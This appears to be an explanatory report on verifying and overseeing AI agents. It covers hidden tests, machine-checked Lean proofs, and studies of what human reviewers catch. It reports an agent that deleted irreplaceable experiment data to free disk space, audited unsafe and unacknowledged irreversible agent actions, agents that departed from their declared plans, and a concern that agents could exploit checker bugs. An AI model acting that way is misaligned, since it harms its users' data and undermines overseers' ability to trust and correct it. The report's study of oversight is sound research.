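The hidden tests in BOBA-Bench check an agent's work independently of the agent's own assessment. Cuadron and Gupta used them to study how little feedback an agent needs from an outside check. After each failed submission, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was statistically clear for seven of them.

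Without a message, agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, depending on the model, compared with 28% to 60% with one message. Restarting an agent on the same code without telling it anything didn't help, so the information made the difference. Once an agent had repaired a miss, it failed the next request no more often than if the work had been right from the start.

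When making repairs, an agent that knows only that something is wrong may change working code. With repairs, the share of chains in which a passing test later broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The repair rounds also took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain.

Repeating the message helped less and less. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, eight rounds of "verification failed" raised the share of repaired misses from about 30% to between 54% and 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Naming the failing tests once repaired about as many misses as three rounds of the bare message. So if the total cost in the bus report is wrong, telling the agent that the number of buses doesn't match the city's records should help more than asking it to try again.

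Occasional false alarms did little harm. The researchers rejected correct submissions at random in 100 chains, using two GPT models. After about 98% of the resulting repair rounds, the code still passed its tests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking. The strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of the correct code, so using them in place of the hidden tests would probably help little.

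For systems that delegate, Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the verdict directly to the subagent that did the work, not only to the agent that assigned it. They also advise checking work before anything else builds on it. In a task tree, this would mean testing a leaf's result before merging it.

Someone has to write hidden tests, and they cover only what that person thought to test. The council could still use the same idea if it knows what it spent on bus maintenance last year. It could leave that number out of the request and compare it with the agents' estimate for the current fleet. A match wouldn't prove the whole chapter right, but an estimate that was off by half would show that the chapter needs another look.

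### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. Formal proof is the strongest automatic check available because it can settle whether a result is correct even if no one trusts or understands the agents that produced it.

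In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after settling four questions:

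1. Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem in the proof with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
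4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs can answer the last three, but the first depends on what people mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it because it is false. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check.

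Something similar happened when OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proof "checks in Lean" could easily assume so. In one case, the paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, while the code proves a corollary of that conjecture.

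Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The essential definitions in an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would often have made the theorem false.

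People also had to make sure they could trust the checker. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to approve every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that the number of flaws found in the kernel and other checkers briefly spiked. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a flaw instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

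Using several checkers helps, though they could share a flaw, as independently written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof therefore come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add the conclusion as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI agent, but anyone can repeat them with the same programs.

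People checked the task statement and the final result, and could ignore everything in between, including how the AI had divided the work. This works only if the whole task has a precise statement, which the council's question does not.

### Harm that a correct result can hide

Checking a proof also doesn't cover what the agents did while producing it. Even running the check can be risky, because Lean code can do other things to a computer while it compiles. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written proof, the author ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, in case they deleted files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an exported copy of the Riemann proof with no executable code. These precautions protect the people checking the proof, but they can't undo anything an agent did earlier, such as copying private data or sending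 a message.

Rahman and colleagues found such harm in runs that had passed their tests. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost. The agent finished the project, so the run counted as solved.

The audit identified 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. A simple search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, because the same command can safely clear temporary files in one directory and destroy irreplaceable data in another. Better tests of the finished project would not have prevented that kind of loss either.

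## What do people catch when they oversee running agents?

Many teams that run AI agents still have people check the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in regular use or on trial. Of the 60 who said how long their agent works before a person intervenes, 68% said ten steps or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who said how they evaluate the output, 74% named human checking and 52% named a model acting as judge. The abstract describes these teams as depending primarily on people, though respondents could pick several methods. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and developers may have let agents run longer since.

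In 20 interviews, teams said they restrict agents on purpose. Sixteen of them used workflows with a fixed sequence of tasks. In some systems the agent could only recommend a change, and an engineer made it. When teams used a model as judge, the model scored its confidence in each output, and an expert reviewed the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest.

These figures count checks and don't measure how many mistakes people find. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three main ways people oversee an agent: steering it, monitoring it as it works, and auditing the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly and found that much of the oversight effort comes before the agent starts.

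### Approving a plan

The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. They said that changing a plan was easier than changing finished code. They struggled most with judging how much detail the agent needed, because it might miss requirements that a colleague would infer.

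After the run, several developers also read the plan instead of the code, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. This works only if the agent followed its plan.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with three open models. Each model wrote a plan for a task, and the researchers put the plan into the prompt of an ordinary agent, which still chose its actions one at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

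| Kind of task | Runs that kept to the plan, lowest and highest of three models |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 22% to 27% |
| Software repair | 12% to 25% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28% to 45% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 42% to 68% |

Long plans did worst. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

The test is strict, because a plan fails if the agent misses even one step. An agent with an independent 0.81 probability of carrying out each of six steps would complete all six 28% of the time (0.81⁶ ≈ 0.28), which is about the best rate in the text game. So the agents may have usually carried out most of each plan. Skipping a step can also be sensible, for instance if a web page already shows what the agent was going to search for. Still, someone who approves a ten-step plan can't assume that the agent will carry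 out all ten steps.

A developer can make the plan binding by having a program run it. Oota and colleagues built four such programs:

- One follows a fixed plan to the end.
- One revises the remaining steps after each result.
- One hands subgoals to separate workers.
- One tries several plans and has a judge pick the most promising run.

With these programs, success rose from 48% to 92% in the text game and from 36% to 44% in software repair. Obedience may not explain all of the gains, since the program that did best in the game tries several plans.

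Only the first program holds the agent to the exact plan a person approved, and it can't adapt when something unexpected happens. The second rewrites the plan along the way. The third keeps to the subgoals but leaves open how each worker reaches them, much as the council's approval of "cost, service, emissions" left open the nine leaves. If the council needs a particular step to happen, or never to happen, having a program enforce that rule is safer than relying on the plan.

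No people took part in that experiment, so it can't show whether planning with the agent makes someone a better judge of it. A user study by Gaole He and others suggests that it doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust, meaning trust that rises when the agent is right and falls when it is wrong.

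### Watching the steps

The 17 developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning during a run, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking too long. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, so some stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size explains this. The developers had already divided their work into small tasks, so the agent finished quickly and they could wait for the result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Their habits may not carry over to a tree of agents that runs for hours, where waiting until the end is riskier and watching takes longer.

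Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed what people notice when they do have the means to watch. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web agent whose interface shows the plan, a log of every action, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each participant ran three tasks at once, and the researchers counted how often person and agent together got a finished task wrong:

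- Putting a particular pizza in an online cart: 1 of 9 attempts.
- Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site: 5 of 10.
- Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes: 10 of 12.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

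Noticing a problem did not always make the right answer clear. The three participants who noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. Any of these could be right for some family. Similarly, an officer who noticed the fifteen-year comparison in the bus report might still have to ask the council about it.

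Participants found the log long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. A person who comes back late may also find that the agent has already acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight during a run needs four things: a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on the risk, an independent basis for judgment, and the power to stop the action. Someone who happens to glance at the live view has at most the power to stop the action.

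### Answering a request for help

People don't have to watch an agent constantly if it asks for help when it needs it. Participants in the Magentic-UI study liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into a single interruption. When asked to approve an action, some wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse.

Asking about every choice would tire people, so the agent has to identify which choices matter. In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to do this and guessed a price that a parent could have looked up. An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake has no reason to ask about it.

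How well a system selects cases for review can matter as much as its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite *READY or Not*, by Veronica Chatrath and others, which compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from the first system and 29.6% from the second. The second system was probably better at picking out the cases it had got wrong. However, review raises reliability only when reviewers spot the mistakes, which they often fail to do.

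### Reviewing the result

The best measurement of what people catch comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions said that passing the checks guaranteed only basic functionality.

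Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They were confident whether or not they fixed it, and after 79% of the misses they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Neither would a test with a cancelled charge, although that looks like a careful test. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

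| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the participant did not recognize what it meant.

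More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but part of that difference must be the time spent on the repair. They also went without typing for a larger share of the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

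People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they fixed. A manager could not use these ratings to compare two reviewers, because some people generally rate themselves higher than others do, but a reviewer who feels less thorough than usual has some reason to look again.

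The 39% applies to these defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and only 8% in another. Some also said they had put in less effort because nothing depended on the result.

Professional developers described similar habits in the interviews. Several took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some felt they had to trust the agent when it wrote in a programming language they didn't know. They found its code slower to read than their own, and each correction meant reading it again in case something else had changed. But one developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked.

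A council officer reading the bus report could easily stop at the first row of the table. Anyone can add up the columns and open a few links in any report, but comparing the maintenance estimate with last year's spending is a check specific to this one.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor oversight is partly a product of the arrangement itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

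1. An agent produces more text and more decisions than a person can follow, and asks for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve (*approval fatigue*).
2. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), and more so when they see the suggestion before forming their own view.
3. People who delegate the work get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation.
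4. Developers may train later models on these people's approvals, and so reward work that nobody examined properly.

If this is right, adding more approval requests could make oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents, but they want developers to build in pauses at important points and displays that help a returning person understand what the agent is doing. They also want employers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them out of reviewing, and keep their skills in use.

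The experiments support the second step best, since people accepted wrong work and felt sure about it. The evidence that smooth running makes people less vigilant is weaker. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well before the visible failure (39%) and after it (40%).

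Participants improved within that single session, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks produced evidence of the defect, and participants interpreted that evidence correctly more often. Between the two rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first solutions had done. One participant said an unexpected failure had suggested there might be a trap in the questions. So feedback probably helped, but in ordinary work nobody tells reviewers within the hour that they missed a silent defect, and often nobody knows.

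Skill loss is harder to test. Better programmers found more defects, so losing skill would presumably hurt. But participants who said they often used agents did no worse than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against the third step, because the study was small and lasted one session, while the argument is about years of use. The researchers had interviewed twelve other people beforehand, and one felt that relying on AI was making their coding skills rusty, but that is a personal impression. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the developer interviews as evidence that experienced people take shortcuts. The interviews do show this, but they can't show that using agents caused a decline in skill. Passi also worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

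### Can a better interface restore useful review?

One reply is that people miss mistakes because they see the wrong things. On this view, a shorter and better organised display could make review work again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished run:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text gave the answer and the reasons for it, with links to screenshots.
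- A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers with each design. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification and six and a half with the others. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed between designs.

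Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because each box can name a sensible step, such as "find the youth price", even when the agent carried it out badly. The developers who read the plan instead of the code ran the same risk. But participants also felt lost when a design showed too little of the process, and some went back to the full log.

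For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the log, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption led to the relevant entry and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages make it possible to work out the counts:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
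|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time, but participants accepted exactly as many wrong answers as they did with the ordinary log. Its small advantage in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the log. Participants were also more confident in their mistakes with the new interface, although the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few of them.

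The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own log, so any requirement that the agent wrongly logged as met also got a check mark. The checklist made the agent's account easier to read but gave participants nothing to compare it with. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. Few people would redo the task in everyday use.

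Clearer displays can help people work faster, but the evidence that they help people find mistakes is weak so far. Other designs have been tested less with agents. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on *cognitive forcing*, in which the interface makes people think about a problem before they rely on the AI's answer, and this changed how much people over-relied on it. The pauses that Mitchell and colleagues recommend follow a similar idea. The READY figures suggest that selective requests for help can reduce the number of cases to review, but they don't measure how often reviewers judge well-chosen cases correctly.

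Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface should show what passing checks establish and which requirements nobody has tested. They haven't tried this, but it addresses the stage where most of their participants went wrong. In the bus report, a check mark beside "maintenance costs have a source" could reassure an officer even if an agent had invented the source. A note that no one has compared the estimate with the city's own accounts would show the officer what to do next.

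## What happened when people divided tasks among people?

Before language models could plan and delegate, researchers ran experiments in which people wrote the plans for dividing a task into a tree of subtasks, did the leaf tasks and merged the results. Several failures now seen in agent systems also occurred in these experiments.

### A crowd that plans its own work

Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented Turkomatic in 2012. It passed a request to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, and let them organise the work:

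1. A worker read the task and judged whether it was simple enough to do for the pay on offer.
2. If it was, a worker did it.
3. If it was not, a worker split it into subtasks, and each of these went back to step 1.
4. Once the subtasks were finished, another worker merged the results.

In the first test, the people who had made the requests did not intervene while the crowd worked. Some workers kept splitting tasks without end. Workers abandoned other tasks, and one abandoned leaf can hold up every merge above it. A request for department chairs, meaning the heads of university departments, returned chairs from IKEA. Anyone who sees a subtask without the original request can easily make this mistake.

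Some arithmetic shows why endless splitting is hard to avoid without a depth limit. Let s be the chance that a worker splits a task instead of doing it, and b the number of subtasks in each split. A task then produces sb new tasks on average. If sb is below 1, the expected size of the whole tree is

1 + sb + (sb)² + … = 1/(1 − sb).

With a 30% chance of splitting and three subtasks per split, the average tree has 10 tasks. With four subtasks per split, the average number of subtasks per task, sb, is 1.2, and about one tree in eight never stops growing. Workers ought to split less often as tasks get smaller, which would keep the tree finite, but Turkomatic's workers did not reliably do this.

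Having workers vote on plans didn't help weed out bad splits, because voters favoured the more detailed plans. A longer list of steps can look more careful, and people who only vote on it don't have to carry it out. In the formula above, a preference for detail raises b.

In the second test, the requesters watched the tree as it grew and edited it, and they got usable results after a few interventions. Expert workers also got usable results without much help from a requester. So part of what the requesters contributed may have been competent planning, which a better planner could have supplied instead. Both tests were too small and informal to show how much supervision or skill improves the work.

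### What one correction undoes

A correction in Turkomatic could invalidate work that other workers had already done. Changing a task invalidated the subtree below it, the merges above it and the later siblings (tasks that came after it under the same parent), whose workers might have used the earlier result.

Under this rule, how much work an edit to the bus report undid would depend heavily on which subtask was edited. If an officer reworded the emissions subtask after the report was finished, agents would have to redo that branch and the final merge, but the eight nodes in the cost and service branches would remain valid. If the officer reworded the cost subtask, which comes first, all three branches and the final merge would be invalid.

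The rule is overcautious when sibling tasks are independent. For example, findings about battery manufacture still hold if the council wants a different purchase price. The plan graphs that He and colleagues use show which tasks depend on which, so a system could use them to keep such results. A correction still requires the least rework before any dependent work has begun. In a tree that grows as it runs, dependent work begins at a different time for each node, so either a person has to be watching or the system has to wait.

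### Solving problems without seeing the whole

Ought, the non-profit behind the guide to factored cognition, wanted to know whether people could solve a problem when none of them had time to take in all of it. Its first experiments used a method it called *factored generation*, in which participants broke a task into easier ones, delegated those, and used the answers to complete the original.

Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Most sessions were spent on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A web app called Mosaic showed each participant one small part of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups therefore finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought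 they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Some of the difficulty came from the rules. Ninety-second turns made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much participants could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. It also introduced *oracles*, participants with full information and unlimited time, who answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. The group answered the rest. This saved much work, but a tree with oracles no longer tests whether the whole problem can be divided. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

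*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a second experiment, Relay, which replaced the tree with a chain. 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone new. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

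The number is low partly because the players were spread thinly across the problems. They put in about 48 hours altogether, or 72 minutes per problem. That is about as long as one player working alone would have needed (20 to 90 minutes), with no extra time for reading other people's notes. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Some players might also have failed on their own, because skill at such puzzles varied widely.

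The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse, because forty-one players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total and a one-line bug still remained at the end. The bug set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and no player found it in ten minutes. A person working alone might have made the same mistake, but could have kept the whole program in mind while looking for it.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the entire turn reading. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one problem, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counted as a failure.

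Players also learned to help the next person by marking which notes to read and which to ignore, restating the problem in simpler terms, and writing tests for parts of the code. Learning these habits took several attempts, and most players made only a few attempts. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay work by inexperienced people is probably less efficient than working alone. They don't extend this conclusion to experienced teams, which might do much better.

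### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to *factored evaluation*, in which people divide the job of judging an answer instead of the job of producing it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a grammar question. Participants in factored generation have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while those in factored evaluation have to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question.

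Ought gave four reasons for the change:

- If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability with a tree of small tasks.
- Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku.
- Factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interesting task. Oracles could replace whole subtrees, but someone still had to choose which parts to expand. If an adversary chooses them, looking for a place where the decomposition fails, the exercise is already close to factored evaluation.
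- For training AI systems, examples of good work are not enough unless a system can copy them exactly. A method of evaluation also says which of two imperfect attempts is better.

These reasons fit the council, which does not want to write the report itself but needs to know whether to believe it.

In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One defended the honest answer, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong one. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between two expert answers. This continued until judges could choose without asking more questions.

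These trees also grew large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict at the root, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people. At six questions per judge, two full levels of a tree contain 6 + 36 = 42 questions. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and yielded to each other on everything else. The work then grows linearly with the tree's depth instead of exponentially, but the result depends on the experts finding the branch that matters.

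Ought had hoped people would discover good strategies by playing to win, but many of the strategies applied only to the game's rules or the music reviews. In one strategy, participants asked the experts to split their answers into separate claims and give evidence for each. In another, they asked the experts which procedure the judge should use, then followed it. No strategy seemed sufficient alone, and Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them on much smaller trees.

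### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% sure whether the claim was true. The expert then built the best case for the claim, as a tree of supporting subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

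The judges never saw the review or the whole tree. One might see only a subclaim and the quotations for and against it. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and be told to assume the subclaims were true. Each judge estimated the probability that the step was sound. At least four people judged every step, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

The researchers compared three depths. At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no evidence. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and depth 2 added a layer of subclaims, for an average of 4.2 steps per tree. With no evidence, the judges performed at chance, as intended. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when forced to choose they were right about 20 of 51. This showed that people could not simply guess which claims were true.

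Turning several probabilities into one verdict requires two choices. The first is which judgment to use, such as the median or one of the lowest. The second is how high it must be for a step to pass. The researchers chose both after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were right |
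|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The first row shows how much the fitting could achieve without any evidence. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Depths 1 and 2 did better, and both beat the baseline under a range of settings, so the evidence helped judges tell some true claims from false ones. But the experiment doesn't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, because the two differ by about one claim in each column and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read.

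The judges disagreed widely about the same step. On average they also leaned towards believing claims, even those the expert had written to be false. At depth 2, the best setting used nearly the lowest judgment for each step and failed the step if that judgment was below about 23%. A typical tree received around 32 judgments, so one very doubtful judge could be enough to make it fail. This kept out false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones.

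At a more ordinary setting, out of 49 claims, the method accepted nine false ones and rejected twelve true ones. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps.

The weakest-step rule also makes longer arguments harder to pass. If steps passed independently, accepting 42% of true claims with an average of 4.2 steps would mean each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, only 7% of true arguments with 13 steps would pass. Ought expected larger trees to make individual steps easier, which would raise the rate. It hoped trees of depth 5 would eventually work, but this experiment could not test that.

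### Evidence that was missing from the piece

In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, they had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the politics, described the controversy, and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer valued the film's artistic treatment of history.

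The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation can't show that a claim lacks evidence. Ought proposed allowing claims as rebuttals, supported by their own evidence. An officer checking a merge in the bus report could meet the same problem if each chapter was sound but the recommendation depended on a fact that no chapter established.

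Other failures occurred when a quotation gave real evidence for a false claim, but the rest of the text outweighed it. In one review, the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that the film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults. Several details elsewhere made this clear, including a reference to a college graduate, but they were hard to fit into a short rebuttal. The probability that the claim was true was above 0.6 given only the quotation and below 0.1 given the whole text as well, so a judge who saw only the quotation could reason well and still accept the claim.

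Judges also wrongly rejected twelve claims. Diffuse or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of these rejections. For example, a reviewer might convey approval over a whole paragraph without stating it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight, and in five it was unclear whether the claim was really true. Better preparation could fix some of these problems even if the judges did not improve.

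The claims were also easy in some respects. Ought's staff wrote them, knowing the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The reviews were about a page long. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, although the researchers tried to prevent this and discarded judgments that participants said were affected.

### What do these failures show?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, wrote in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results "do not seem very conclusive." Dai also asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned.

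In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method was bad or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also depended heavily on details of the task and seemed unlikely to hold elsewhere. By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant in which language models answer the small questions. For example, Elicit might divide the question "Was this medical trial double-blind?" into "Was there a placebo?" and "Did the participants know who had received it?" That question is easier to divide than one about the tone of a film review, because researchers already agree on what "double-blind" means.

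The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion in 2022, in what Wentworth called a deliberately uncharitable rant. On this view, nobody needed an experiment to know that people are bad at dividing hard intellectual problems, because companies and bureaucracies try every day. Coordinating the work is difficult even when everyone means well, and few people can do it. A lawyer and a business owner can write a contract together, but Wentworth would expect a better one from a business owner who also knew the law.

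Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line, but objected to relying on division as a general method, because a single subproblem that people can't divide may be enough to ruin the whole. An engineer who joined the discussion said that a team of ten can design something none of its members could design alone, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and end up with overlapping knowledge. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would be unlikely to find.

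Critics answered that large companies usually accomplish more than small ones. This shows that adding people can help, but employees work for months and share plenty of context, so the comparison is weak evidence about work divided into ten-minute pieces.

Wentworth also cited Relay as confirmation, based on a participant's account that the notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the problem alone. The published write-up only partly supports this account, since players did build on each other's work on at least one problem. Relay was also a poor test of task trees because its players worked in a chain and could see the whole problem. The argument trees are closer to the proposal Wentworth was criticizing, and their results were mixed.

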